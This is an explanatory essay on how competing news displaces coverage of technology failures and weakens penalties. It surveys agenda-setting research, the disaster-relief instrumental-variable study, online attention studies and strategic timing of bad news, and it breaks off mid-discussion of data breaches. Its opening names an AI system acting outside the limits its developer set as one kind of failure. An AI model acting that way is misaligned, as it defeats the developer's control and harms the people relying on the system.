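# How competing news events shape accountability for major technology failures

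## How news coverage is supposed to lead to accountability

A technology failure is an event in which a product or system does harm or stops doing what its users depend on. For example, a cloud service might go down, a company might lose its customers' personal records, or an AI system might act outside the limits its developer set. Some failures lead to hearings, fines and recalls, while others lead to very little, and the severity of the harm may not fully explain the difference. People can punish only the failures they know about, and which ones they know about depends partly on what else happened that day. Does a company face lighter consequences for a failure because something bigger was in the news?

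Displacement occurs when an event loses coverage or attention because unrelated news is competing for the same space. This section describes how coverage is supposed to produce penalties, which helps explain why displacement might reduce them.

### From failure to penalty

In the usual account, news coverage leads to accountability through a chain of events. A failure occurs, and someone discloses it, whether the company, a regulator, an outside researcher, a whistleblower, or the people it hurt. Journalists decide whether to cover it and how prominently. Readers and viewers notice, and some come to think the failure matters. They, or the people who answer to them, put pressure on the company, and a penalty follows.

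Several groups can impose that penalty. Investors can sell their shares, and the market penalty is the fall in a company's value attributable to news of the failure. Regulators can investigate, fine, or order a recall. Legislators can hold hearings and write new rules, and courts can award damages. Customers and employees can leave. Follow-up means what people and institutions do about a failure after the first reports, from an investigation to a new law.

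These groups depend on the news to different degrees. A fund manager may read the company's filings, and a safety agency may receive a report the company is legally required to send. A legislator choosing among twenty possible hearings has more reason to care what voters are talking about. So even if other news does displace coverage of a failure, there is no reason to expect every penalty to weaken equally.

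The theory of how news coverage leads to accountability is best developed for politicians, and *The Political Economy of Attention and Electoral Accountability* (Balles, Matter and Stutzer, 2024) surveys it. Voters cannot watch everything their representatives do, so representatives have room to pursue their own interests. The prospect of losing the next election restrains them only if voters learn how they behaved. Publishing the information is not enough, because few people go looking for it. Most pick it up while following the news or making private decisions. Much the same should hold for a company that discloses a security flaw on a page nobody visits, because the public still doesn't learn of the flaw. Companies are more sensitive than politicians to the news of the day, because there is no equivalent of a scheduled election for judging them, so the judgement tends to come while the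 failure is still news, or not at all.

Some scholars have compared good journalism to a burglar alarm, which can stay quiet most of the time as long as it alerts the public when something is seriously wrong. The political scientist W. Lance Bennett objected that the news raises many false alarms, and that the comparison doesn't account for real problems that set off no alarm. This can happen when other news displaces coverage of a problem.

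### Agenda-setting

The link from coverage to public concern has the longest research record. *Agenda-Setting Theory* (Weiss, 2009) describes a study that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw conducted during the 1968 US presidential campaign. They asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also analysed the political news in the nine sources those voters used: four local newspapers, *The New York Times*, *Time*, *Newsweek*, and the evening newscasts of NBC and CBS. When they ranked the issues by the share of voters who named them and by the share of coverage, the two rankings were almost identical.

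McCombs and Shaw published evidence in 1972 that news coverage influences which issues people consider important, an effect they called agenda-setting. Their claim is limited to what people think about. Someone can come to regard data security as a serious problem without deciding that a particular company deserves a fine.

A match between two rankings also doesn't show the direction of influence. Editors might be following their readers' worries, or both might be reacting to the same events. McCombs himself later accepted that the Chapel Hill study gave only limited evidence of causation, in *The Agenda-Setting Theory* (McCombs and Valenzuela, 2007). The paper goes on to describe studies that tried to provide more evidence.

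*Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs* (Iyengar, Peters and Kinder, 1982) reports experiments on whether television news changes which national problems viewers consider important. The researchers paid residents of New Haven, Connecticut, to watch a newscast on each of four consecutive days. Participants believed it was the previous evening's broadcast, but the researchers had edited it. In the first experiment, one group saw four added stories, totalling eighteen minutes, about weaknesses in American defence, and a control group saw none. The first group ranked defence sixth of eight national problems before the broadcasts and second afterwards, while its rank in the control group did not change. The groups had only 13 and 15 people, but a second experiment produced similar shifts for defence and for pollution.

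In a field experiment, researchers arranged for news outlets to run stories on chosen policy areas at randomly selected times. *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas* (2017) reports that the stories raised online discussion of each area over the week by about 63% of a normal day's volume. But Anand, King and colleagues found limited influence in four experiments with a major news organisation, described in *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (2025).

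Heavy coverage can also fail to convince the public that a subject is important. According to McCombs's *The Agenda-Setting Role of the Mass Media*, the scandal over President Clinton and Monica Lewinsky filled the American news for months without persuading most of the public that it was a good basis for judging the president. To explain this, McCombs argues that people take their priorities from the news when a subject seems relevant to them and they feel unsure about it. In one comparison, television's ranking of issues correlated with the audience's at +0.05 among people with little need for such guidance and +0.55 among those with a great need for it.

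By McCombs and Valenzuela's benchmark, agenda-setting usually takes one to two months of repeated coverage, although effects have appeared within a week. Displacement on a single crowded news day should therefore do little harm to a story that reporters return to the next morning, but much more to one that gets only one chance at coverage, because editors seldom revive a story they passed over a few days earlier.

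### Why attention runs short

Competing news can do harm because the public cannot worry about everything at once. The economist Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted in Balles and colleagues), because information uses up the attention of the people who receive it.

*The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) models public life as a competition among social problems for places in several arenas, including the news media. Each arena has a finite "carrying capacity", so a problem's prominence depends on its rivals and on how much drama its promoters can sustain, as well as on how bad the problem is. The arenas are connected, and success in one helps a problem succeed in the others. A story that editors drop on its first day therefore loses that help as well as the day's coverage.

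Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, gave rough figures for these limits. An American network newscast of the time ran about 22 minutes excluding advertisements, enough for 12 to 15 stories. *The New York Times* regularly put seven or eight stories on its front page. More channels can increase the supply of news without increasing the audience's capacity to follow it. When interviewers let people name as many important issues as they liked, the average person named no more than four or five.

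From this Zhu argued that agenda-setting is a zero-sum game, in which one issue can rise only if another falls, and set out a model to test the idea. With a single rival issue it reads:

ΔP = b(M × Q) − c(N × P)

P is the share of the public that names the main issue as the country's most important problem, and ΔP is the change in that share from one week to the next. Q is the share that names the rival issue. M and N are the amounts of news about the main issue and the rival. All values on the right-hand side are from the week before. The first term describes recruitment, in which people who had been worrying about something else shift to the main issue because of news about it. The second describes defection, in which people shift away from the main issue because of news about the rival. The coefficients b and c measure the strength of these two effects.

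Zhu applied the model to the federal budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991, using national polls, the front page of *The New York Times* and the three networks' evening news. As the theory predicts, news coverage of the deficit and the war each drew public concern away from the other, with similar strength (coefficients of about 0.53 and 0.47). Concern shifted to the war after Iraq invaded Kuwait in August, and to the deficit around the government shutdown in October.

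The recession was an exception. News about the war or the deficit increased concern about it, probably because reporters kept speculating about how they would affect the economy. Unrelated news takes attention away from a story, but related news may add to it, so a second big outage in the same week could make the first one look worse.

The test has weaknesses, most of which Zhu acknowledged. The three issues covered only about 40% of what people named in the polls, and national totals cannot show that the same individuals switched from one worry to another. Thirty years later, *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022) still treated it as an open question whether public issues mostly compete or mostly support one another.

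Competition between individual news items is more plausible than competition between broad issues, and it can occur even without a fixed number of broadcast minutes. On Digg, a website where users voted for stories they liked, an item's expected popularity depended strongly on how many others appeared at about the same time, according to *An individual-based model of collective attention* (2009). For television, researchers can gauge how crowded a day's news is with measures of news pressure, such as the minutes newscasts give to their top three stories.

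Competing news should mainly displace coverage of marginal failures, which editors would cover on a quiet day but ignore on a busy one. A catastrophic failure will lead the news on almost any day, and a trivial one will never make the news.

### Failures people feel and failures they read about

People also learn about some problems without journalists. In *The Variable Nature of News Media Influence*, Zucker (1978) argued that news has more influence on opinion the less "obtrusive" an issue is (the less people encounter it in their own lives) and the less time it has been prominent in the media. Television coverage moved public opinion on pollution, drug abuse and energy, which most people knew about second-hand, but not on the cost of living or unemployment. McCombs and Valenzuela illustrate the difference with inflation, which shoppers notice at the till, and a budget deficit, which hardly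 anyone would know about if reporters did not write about it.

Later research broadly agrees. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004), in *Agenda-Setting Research*, describe the evidence on agenda-setting as mixed but supportive overall, especially for unobtrusive issues, which people rarely experience directly. One result from the New Haven experiments may fit this pattern. Viewers who saw eight extra stories about inflation did not come to think it more important. But they had already rated it 18.5 out of 20 before the first broadcast, which left little room for an increase, so we cannot tell from this result whether personal experience made the difference.

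In technology, this distinction separates a service outage, which people feel directly, from a hidden data leak. Suppose a payment network stops working for six hours on a Friday. Shoppers cannot pay by card, shopkeepers lose sales, and the company's phone lines fill up. An earthquake on the same day may push the outage off the front page, but the people affected will still know it happened.

Now suppose someone copies the same network's customer records. Every card keeps working. If fraud follows, it may come months later, with nothing to connect it to the leak. Customers learn of the leak only if somebody tells them, and many never will if the company's announcement coincides with the earthquake. Displacement should therefore protect the company much more after the leak, even if the leak does greater harm.

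The contrast has limits. A letter to each affected customer can partly replace a news report, although it will not normally prompt a response from investors and legislators who receive no letter. Part of a directly felt failure can also stay hidden. Everyone knew that the cards had stopped working, but only an investigation can establish that the company had skipped its backup tests, and the public learns of that finding from the news. Zucker was also writing about long-running public issues, so extending the idea to single corporate failures is a reasonable inference that his data did not test.

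### Chance, choice and the passage of time

A failure may get little attention for reasons other than accidental displacement by other news. In the leak example, the company might discover the leak in March but hold the announcement until the day before a national election. An unexpected earthquake then takes up the little news space the election had left. By the time the regulator publishes its findings a year later, few people remember the case. These are three separate problems, and a reform that fixed one would not fix the others.

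A company uses strategic timing when it holds back an announcement so that fewer people will notice it. If its bad news comes out before busy news days more often than its good news does, or if the problems it discovers go undisclosed until a distraction arrives, someone is probably choosing the timing. It is still strategic timing if the attempt fails and the story gets out anyway. A fixed deadline for disclosure is the natural remedy because it takes away the company's choice of when to disclose.

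An earthquake that happens to push a technology failure out of the news displaces it by chance. To measure the effect of chance displacement, researchers need to compare similar failures on busy and quiet news days, using only failures whose dates nobody chose with the news in mind. Balles and colleagues distinguish between politicians who exploit shifts of attention they can foresee, such as a scheduled event, and those who exploit sudden shocks. A company with a press release ready can do either, so even when the competing event is a surprise, researchers need cases where the company was not free to choose the date. A disclosure deadline doesn't prevent chance displacement, and might even force a company to announce on a day crowded with other news. The remedy has to work after the coverage stage, for instance through an investigation that the law requires whether or not the failure gets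 public attention.

The forgotten findings are an example of fading, the loss of interest in a story over time, which is part of a wider cycle of rising and falling public attention. Fading is the hardest of the three to isolate, because new stories help make old ones fade. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) argued against treating the attention cycle and competition between issues as rival ideas, because the cycle describes how attention changes and competition helps explain why. Researchers could test for fading by following comparable failures for months to see whether interest falls even when little else is happening. If it does, removing competing news would not sustain interest, and accountability would depend on dates set in advance, such as a deadline for the regulator's report and a hearing to discuss it.

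## How other news reduces coverage of an event and the official response

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people and affected 40,000. On the same day, a 15-year-old shot and wounded six classmates at Heritage High School near Atlanta, a month after the Columbine High School massacre. American television networks covered the shooting extensively but not the storm, whose victims received no US government relief. About a year earlier, a similar storm in India had killed 250 people and also affected 40,000. There was less other breaking news then, and the networks covered that storm. Two days later the US ambassador, Richard Celeste, declared it a disaster, and its victims received American relief.

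Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, begin with these two storms and then test whether the same thing happened across thousands of disasters. Natural disasters suit this test because nobody chooses when they strike, so whether other news displaces them is a matter of chance. Eisensee and Strömberg also test whether officials did less when a disaster lost coverage. Most later research on displacement builds on their study.

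The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, part of the US Agency for International Development, can help only after someone, usually the American ambassador in the affected country, declares a disaster. Until 2002 a declaration released up to $25,000, and officials then decided whether to send more. The sum was small, but in the 2002 fiscal year other US agencies added an average of four dollars to every dollar the office spent on a disaster. The ambassador also had discretion, since one criterion was that a response should serve the interests of the US government. In these respects a declaration resembles a regulator's decision to open an investigation, which can also lead to a larger response.

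### Why a correlation between coverage and aid proves little

Disasters that appeared on the network news were 29 percentage points more likely to receive relief than others, after controlling for country, type of disaster, year and month. This gap does not show that coverage caused the relief, because an earthquake that destroys a city will attract both reporters and aid, even if the coverage does not affect the aid.

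Adjusting for the numbers of people killed and affected reduces the gap to between 13 and 16 points. But these numbers do not fully describe a disaster. They are a poor measure of how badly the survivors are faring, for example, which may influence both editors and ambassadors. Officials may also influence the news by alerting journalists to a disaster they already want to help with. The political scientist Jonathan Mermin, whom Eisensee and Strömberg quote, found that influential politicians had spoken about the crisis in Somalia before television networks decided to cover it, although people often credit television with bringing about the American intervention there in 1992.

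To get around these problems, the study uses an instrumental variable, or instrument, which is something that affects whether a disaster gets coverage but has no other connection with whether it gets relief. Here the instrument is the amount of other news. A shooting in Georgia, for example, does not change the severity of a storm in India. If disasters receive less relief when stories like the shooting fill the news, the probable reason is that they lost coverage.

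Two equations express the idea:

news* = β₁ × news pressure + β₂ × Olympics + β′θ + ω

relief* = α₁ × news + α′θ + ε

The first equation describes the networks' decision. They cover a disaster if its newsworthiness, News*, is above zero. Newsworthiness depends on how crowded the news is, whether the Olympic Games are on, the disaster's recorded features such as type, country and death toll (θ), and everything the researchers cannot observe (ω). The second equation describes the officials' decision in the same way. They provide relief if Relief*, which is how worthwhile relief seems to them, is above zero. News equals 1 if the networks covered the disaster and 0 if they did not, so α₁ measures the effect of coverage on relief.

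A simple comparison of relief for covered and uncovered disasters is misleading because unrecorded suffering raises both ω and ε, the unmeasured influences in the two equations. News pressure and the Olympics, however, appear only in the equation for coverage. The researchers therefore estimated how much these two factors change the chance of coverage, then measured how relief varied with that part of coverage alone. The method works only if other news affects coverage but has no direct effect on relief, so most of the possible objections concern that assumption.

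### Measuring how crowded the news is

The sample contains 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002, more than half of them floods and storms. They come from an international database of events that killed at least 10 people, affected at least 100, or led to a state of emergency or a call for international help. The researchers searched an archive of U.S. evening newscasts on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They counted a disaster as covered if a story mentioned both the country and the type of disaster between two days before the event and 40 days after it. The networks covered about one disaster in ten, and about one in five received relief.

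News pressure is the median number of minutes that the networks' newscasts give to their first three news segments on a given day. On 5 August 1968, during the Republican convention, these segments lasted 430 seconds on CBS, 490 on ABC and 600 on NBC, so news pressure was 490 seconds, or about eight minutes. When a jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder on 3 October 1995, the first three segments averaged sixteen and a half minutes, the highest figure of that year, and NBC reported nothing else. Because the newscasts had a fixed length, time spent on the verdict left less time for other news.

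For each disaster, the researchers averaged news pressure over the following 40 days. They also adjusted for the year and month. News pressure is usually low in May and June and high in September and November, and storms and floods are also seasonal. These patterns could otherwise create a misleading connection.

The Olympics provide a separate test. Organisers set the dates years in advance, independently of any disaster. The researchers rejected elections and disasters inside the United States as instruments because these affect politics directly. The period included 18 Games, from Mexico City in 1968 to Salt Lake City in 2002, and the networks broadcast an average of 3.6 stories a day about the Games while they were on. The Games overlapped with the weeks in which the networks might have reported 448 of the disasters.

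### What happened to coverage and relief

Both instruments reduced coverage, and both reduced relief.

| Competing news | Change in chance of coverage | Change in chance of relief | Estimated effect of coverage on relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 more minutes on the top three segments | −4 points | −3 points | 0.74 |
| Olympic Games | −5 points | −6 points | 1.1 |

An increase of 2.4 minutes is two standard deviations, roughly the difference between a fairly quiet period and a fairly busy one. The effects are large given that only about 10% of disasters received coverage and 20% received relief.

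The last column follows from the other two. Suppose 1,000 disasters happen in quiet periods and 1,000 similar ones happen when news pressure is 2.4 minutes higher. In the busy periods, the networks cover 40 fewer disasters and the government helps with 30 fewer. If lost coverage is the only reason for the lost relief, those 30 must be among the 40 that the networks dropped. Coverage therefore determined whether relief came in 30 of those 40 cases, or 0.75. Eisensee and Strömberg get almost the same figure, 0.74, when they use news pressure as the only instrument.

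The same division for the Olympics gives 6/5 = 1.2, and the estimate from the full data is 1.1. Taken literally, an estimate of 1.1 means that coverage raised the probability of relief by 110 percentage points, which is impossible. Imprecision probably explains this. Few disasters overlapped with the Games, so the loss of coverage could plausibly have been anywhere from close to zero to almost double the estimate. The loss of relief is similarly uncertain, and the ratio of the two is even less certain. A ratio above 1 could also arise if the Games reduced relief in some way unrelated to coverage. A statistical test found no significant disagreement between the two instruments, but with estimates this imprecise, it could easily miss a moderate one.

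Using both instruments together and adjusting for disaster severity gives an estimated effect of 0.68, with a standard error of about 0.25. The true effect could therefore be as low as about 0.2 or close to the maximum of 1. The evidence that coverage affected relief is much stronger than the evidence for any particular size of effect.

By the study's estimates, a disaster in the busiest news period needed about 5.6 times as many deaths as one in the quietest period to have the same chance of relief. Each extra minute of news pressure lowers the probability of relief by 0.0078, and each increase of one in the natural logarithm of deaths raises it by 0.0442. News pressure differed by 9.77 minutes between the busiest and quietest periods. Offsetting that difference requires the logarithm of deaths to rise by 0.0078 × 9.77 / 0.0442, or about 1.72, which is equivalent to multiplying deaths by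 about 5.6. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief.

The type and location of a disaster affected coverage even more than competing news did. To have the same chance of appearing on the network news, a food shortage would have to kill about 39,000 people for every person killed by a volcano, and a disaster in Africa would have to kill 45 times as many people as one in Europe. Competing news is therefore one of several reasons a serious event can go unreported, and an event of a kind that rarely interests editors may get no coverage even when there is little other news.

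### Marginal events

The 70-point effect is much larger than the difference of at most 16 points that coverage made in the simple comparison, but the two figures describe different sets of disasters.

The instrumental-variable estimate applies only to marginal events, those whose coverage depends on how busy the news is. For these events, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 70 percentage points. The estimate does not measure the effect of coverage for other disasters, because competing news made no difference to their coverage. The 16-point figure is an average over all disasters, and the researchers treat it as a probable upper limit because unrecorded severity most likely inflates it.

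Coverage should matter most for marginal events, because the features that make a disaster newsworthy also make officials likely to respond. Relief went to 80% of disasters whose recorded features gave them more than a 90% chance of coverage, but to only 10% of those with less than a 10% chance. The 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake and tsunami would have brought relief whatever the networks did, and a very small landslide would probably have brought none. The disasters in between were the ones for which a news story could change the decision. A simple comparison of covered and uncovered disasters supports this account, since the gap in relief was 23 percentage points when the chance of coverage was about even and close to zero when coverage was almost certain or almost impossible.

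Few disasters were marginal in this sense. An increase of 2.4 minutes in news pressure removed coverage from about four in every hundred. The 70-point figure therefore does not apply to disasters in general, nor does it mean that any failure announced on a busy day has a 70% chance of escaping a response.

Marginal disasters that missed coverage one day were also unlikely to get it later. Of the disasters that the networks reported, 85% appeared in the news on only one day. Editors usually ran the first story within days of the event, and the chance of a first story fell quickly until about 20 days after it. This fits the expectation that displacement most harms stories that get only one chance at coverage.

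### Did the same events distract officials?

The most serious objection to the study is that other major events might reduce relief directly. During a war or a political scandal, ambassadors and their superiors in Washington may have less time for a flood abroad. Relief would then fall even if television coverage had no influence.

The Olympics are less open to this objection than news pressure is, because sport makes few demands on officials. But some Games had political consequences, including the summer Games of 1968, 1972, 1980 and 1984. When Eisensee and Strömberg removed those four, the relationship between the Olympics and relief hardly changed (the coefficient was −0.126 instead of −0.123). The estimated effects of baseball's World Series, which is even less political, on coverage and relief were close to those of the Olympics but not statistically significant, so they add only a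 little support.

To check whether competing news affects relief by distracting officials, the researchers left out disasters that occurred during the third of each year when news pressure was highest. This left a comparison between ordinary and quiet periods. A crisis may take up officials' time, but they seem unlikely to become more willing to declare a disaster just because there is little other news. The estimated effect of coverage on relief stayed about the same, at 0.85, but the smaller sample made it much less precise (standard error 0.46), so the check does not rule out distraction. The best evidence against distraction is that several kinds of competing news gave similar results, including a sporting event that would take up little of an ambassador's time.

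The researchers also found that busy news periods did not coincide with milder disasters, as measured by the numbers killed and affected. Disaster stories themselves take up airtime and so influence news pressure, but when the researchers recalculated news pressure without the days on which any disaster story aired, its estimated effect on coverage hardly changed.

The study measured only television coverage. Newspapers and radio were probably short of space on the same days, so its estimates may also include the effect of losing coverage in those media.

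It also doesn't establish how coverage influences officials. A report might lead viewers to lobby for relief or to care more about the disaster. Officials might instead act quickly because they expect good publicity, or because they take the report as a sign that the public cares. If coverage works by changing public priorities, it may take weeks of repeated reports, as agenda-setting usually does. Celeste's declaration after two days suggests that officials can respond sooner, either to the report itself or to the reaction they expect. One case cannot settle this, but if officials often respond this way, a single missed newscast can affect the official response before public opinion has had time to change.

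### From natural disasters to technology

The sample leaves out technological disasters such as plane crashes because the researchers wanted events whose timing and severity were outside human control, which is often not true of technological failures. Applying their result to technology is therefore an inference.

The inference is reasonable partly because most Americans knew of a flood in Bangladesh only from the news, much as customers learn of a hidden data leak only if someone tells them. Eisensee and Strömberg also expected the same mechanisms to operate in domestic policy, though perhaps less strongly because people have more direct information about events at home.

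Disaster relief helps victims and hardly anyone opposes it, but a fine or a recall costs a company money, and the company can hire lawyers and lobby against it. Officials might need more public pressure to overcome that opposition, in which case losing coverage would hinder penalties more than it hindered relief. Or the company might be strong enough to prevent a penalty even when its failure is widely covered, and then coverage would make little difference. Unlike natural disasters, technology failures also involve a company that can influence when and how the public learns of them.

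The idea of a marginal event applies to technology failures more easily than the study's numbers do. In the earlier example of a payment network, the six-hour outage would probably make the news on almost any day, but the copied customer records might be marginal. The largest failures displace other news. The study lists the two days with the highest news pressure in each year, and several made the list because of technological failures: the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in 1979, the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, and the New York blackouts of 1977 and 2003.

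The researchers published their daily news pressure series so that others could study different outcomes, and suggested examples such as how share prices respond to company announcements. Later studies have applied the measure to subjects including data breaches.

### When similar stories help one another

Competing news does not always reduce coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg found that networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had reported one of the same type, on a different continent, in the previous three days. This was the opposite of the "disaster fatigue" they had looked for, in which editors and audiences lose interest in a disaster because they have just seen another.

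An earthquake in Turkey may make an earthquake in Peru seem part of a larger story. Zhu's result for the recession was similar. But editors may have covered both earthquakes because they were already unusually interested in earthquakes that week. The researchers recognised this and did not use the pattern to estimate the effect of coverage on relief.

*When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) examined 4.2 million online articles that 815 outlets published between April 2020 and December 2021. It identified 98 "media storms", in which at least five outlets each gave a large share of their coverage to one event and the story lasted at least a week. Outlets that covered a storm also published more on its general topic. The topic's share of coverage, excluding articles about the event itself, rose by 1.1 percentage points from its average in the two weeks before the storm to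 its highest level afterwards.

This suggests that a major story lowers the standard related events must meet to be newsworthy. But the figure probably overstates the effect, because the highest of several daily values will usually exceed an average even if nothing has changed. Coverage of the topic also began to rise before the storm did, perhaps because outlets were preparing for an expected trial or vote. Litterer and colleagues describe their results as correlational.

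A data leak announced a week after a rival's leak may get more attention than it would have alone, because reporters already have sources and readers already understand why it matters. Measures such as news pressure count minutes of coverage regardless of subject, so they cannot distinguish related news from unrelated news. They should work best when the leading stories are unrelated to the failure.

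### Displacement online

Eisensee and Strömberg studied a period when much of the American public got its news from half-hour broadcasts. According to the Reuters Institute's *2025 Digital News Report*, engagement with television, print and news websites continues to fall, while people depend more on social media and video platforms. A website has no fixed running time, so it can publish a story about a storm as well as one about a shooting. This removes one reason stories displace each other, but newsrooms still have limited staff and readers have limited time.

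Online news is still selective, despite having more space. *Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) examined how 466 news sources in 123 countries responded to 3,769 disasters abroad since 2016. Unlike the earlier study, it included technological disasters, such as transport accidents. In the three days after an earthquake, articles about the affected country rose by an average of 7.4%, compared with 2.9% after a technological disaster. They did not reliably increase after floods or droughts. The results do not show whether a busy news day makes coverage more selective, because the method removes the influence of each day's global news.

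A study of French Twitter comes closer to testing displacement. In *Social Media Influence Mainstream Media*, Cagé, Hervé and Mazoyer (2022) analysed 531 million tweets and 1.2 million news articles from August to November 2018. They adapted news pressure to social media by counting the retweets, replies and favourites generated by tweets posted in the hour before an event first appeared. They also measured the network centrality of the first users to tweet about the event, meaning how widely their posts usually spread among influential users. Having central users among the first to tweet increased an event's popularity less when that hour was exceptionally busy. Events therefore compete for attention even on a platform with no limit on the number of posts.

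A busy hour on Twitter can also affect professional journalism. Of the events that both Twitter users and news outlets covered, 3,904 appeared first on Twitter. Using the combination of centrality and low pressure as an instrument, Cagé and colleagues estimated that a 50% increase in tweets before the first article raised the number of articles per outlet by 17% of the average. The effect was larger at outlets with no paywall or a soft one, which suggests that editors were looking for clicks. A failure that first comes to light in a researcher's post could thus get less attention from users who are busy with something else, and then from editors who see that few people have shared it. However, the instrument does not isolate the effect of a busy hour on coverage. Cagé and colleagues avoided using pressure alone because newsrooms are often busy at the same time as Twitter.

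Online attention can also expand, at least for a while. *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media* (Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2026) tracked users on the social network Bluesky before and after the conflict between Iran, the United States and Israel began on 28 February 2026. The data contain 645.5 million reposts, in which users share someone else's post. People who reposted more about the conflict often reposted more about other subjects too, so the conflict did not simply replace those subjects.

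The division of their attention did change. Among users active throughout the study, the average share of reposts about the new conflict rose by 2.2 percentage points in the first three months. The share about Israel and Palestine, a closely related subject, rose by 0.3 points, while the share about politics unrelated to any of the study's three conflicts fell by 3.9 points. Displacement and mutual reinforcement would together produce this pattern, but the new conflict cannot account for all of it, because other political content lost more than the new conflict gained, and non-political content gained 1.5 points over the same period. Kalashi and colleagues do not claim to have measured a causal effect. Their three-month periods are also too long to show whether a technology failure lost its only day of attention to other news.

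None of these online studies measures whether lost attention affected an official decision, and people may stop discussing a problem but still care about it. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined all links shared on Facebook in the United States and found that sharing of climate content fell by 80% as COVID-19 spread in the spring of 2020. But *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020, found little sign that concern about climate change had diminished. The two studies cover different countries, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, climate change was already familiar, and people could go on worrying about it without daily reminders. When a technology failure is newly disclosed, people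 who miss the news do not know there is a problem to worry about.

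## How companies and officials time the release of bad news

On 11 September 2001, while the attacks on New York and Washington filled the news, Jo Moore, an adviser in Tony Blair's British government, suggested in a memo to superiors that it was "a very good day to get out anything we want to ...". *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics* (Djourelova and Durante, 2019) cites the memo as an extreme case of a common practice. Blair's government planned its announcements around the Grid, a weekly diary of coming political, cultural and sporting events. In the United States, David Gergen, a communications assistant to Ronald Reagan, advised releasing unwelcome news at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon.

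Governments and companies can time an announcement strategically only if they control its date. A company cannot choose when to reveal a leak if the hacker has already posted the data online. They usually also need to know in advance which days will be full of other news. Moore tried to exploit an unexpected event, but an election, a cup final or a week of company results is easier to plan for. Finally, they must benefit from getting less attention, as a company does when it has lost its customers' records.

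Researchers can test whether companies and officials time unpopular actions to avoid attention. If they do, those actions should coincide with busy news days that they could have foreseen, and not with unexpected events. The pattern should disappear for actions that are too urgent to postpone or unlikely to attract criticism.

### Military attacks and executive orders

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, looked for this pattern in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They compared daily records of attacks by both sides between 2000 and 2011 with news pressure on American networks, excluding stories about Israel or Palestine. They also listed scheduled political and sporting events that dominated US news, such as primaries and presidential inaugurations.

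Israeli forces carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days just before predictable major news events and on 38.7% of other days, according to Zhuravskaya's 2017 summary in *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines*. The number of victims per day was also about 1.5 times as high just before these events as on other days. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no significant increase in attacks when natural disasters unexpectedly filled the news.

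Attacks with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians, tended to come before busy news days. Attacks with light weapons did not, and neither did targeted killings, which the army carries out whenever it gets the chance. The researchers found no sign that Palestinian groups timed their attacks to the US news. These groups have mixed motives, since coverage may turn Americans against them but help them recruit and raise money elsewhere.

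The attacks came the day before a busy news day instead of on the day itself, apparently because of how the networks covered them. Reports on the day after an attack were as likely as same-day reports to give the number of victims, but they more often showed funerals and interviews with relatives, which does more damage to Israel's image.

American politicians are also busy around elections and inaugurations, so the Israeli government might have been avoiding their attention as well as the networks'. But commanders did consider coverage: Moshe Ya'alon, the incoming chief of staff, said in 2002 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark because they were harder to photograph then.

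Djourelova and Durante applied a similar test to 1,647 executive orders from 1979 to 2016. US presidents use these orders to direct the government without a vote in Congress, and can sign them on any day. When the president's opponents controlled at least one chamber of Congress, presidents were 2.3 percentage points more likely to sign an order if news pressure was five minutes higher the following day. The usual chance was about 10%, so this is an increase of nearly a quarter.

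When the president's own party controlled Congress, the researchers found no such pattern. Presidents then have less reason to hide an order, because Congress is less likely to attack it. News about executive orders was associated with a rise of 0.7 percentage points in public disapproval of the president under divided government, but with no measurable change under unified government. Busy news days also reduced coverage of the orders, with five extra minutes of news pressure cutting their airtime by about 75%.

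The researchers used vocabulary to sort television stories into anticipated news, marked by words such as "inauguration", and surprises, marked by words such as "earthquake". Only anticipated news predicted when presidents signed orders. Presidents did not time orders on routine government operations or orders that had already been in the news in the previous week.

This is good evidence that someone in the White House was timing orders around the news, because it is hard to explain otherwise why the pattern would appear only for controversial orders, foreseeable news and a hostile Congress. But the researchers inferred this from thousands of days, so they could not say which orders the White House had timed.

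### Data breaches

When someone steals a company's customer data, often only the thief and the company know. The company can choose when to announce the theft, as long as it does so before the legal deadline. In the United States, that deadline varies by state from 30 to 90 days, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Companies report data leaks on heavy news days* (2022).

*Data Breach Announcements and Stock Market Reactions* (Foerderer and Schuetz, 2022) investigated whether companies use this freedom to avoid attention. The first of its two studies examined announcements by publicly traded US companies between 2008 and 2018. The Technical University of Munich, where Foerderer works, reports that the study covered more than 8,000 breaches, while *When A Busy News Day May Benefit A Business* (Corzo, 2023), a magazine article from Schuetz's university, gives the number as more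 than 2,700.

The researchers measured news pressure in the business press instead of on television. They counted the items in "What's News: Business & Finance", a front-page column in *The Wall Street Journal*, leaving out any about data breaches.

To isolate the news pressure that companies could foresee, the researchers used as an instrument the dates when many companies were due to publish their quarterly results, which guarantee a large amount of business news. Simply comparing busy days with quiet ones would have been misleading. A company cannot plan around a bank that collapses without warning, so including such days would make deliberate timing harder to detect. Some events, such as a wave of attacks on widely used software, might also both fill the newspaper and bring breaches to light.

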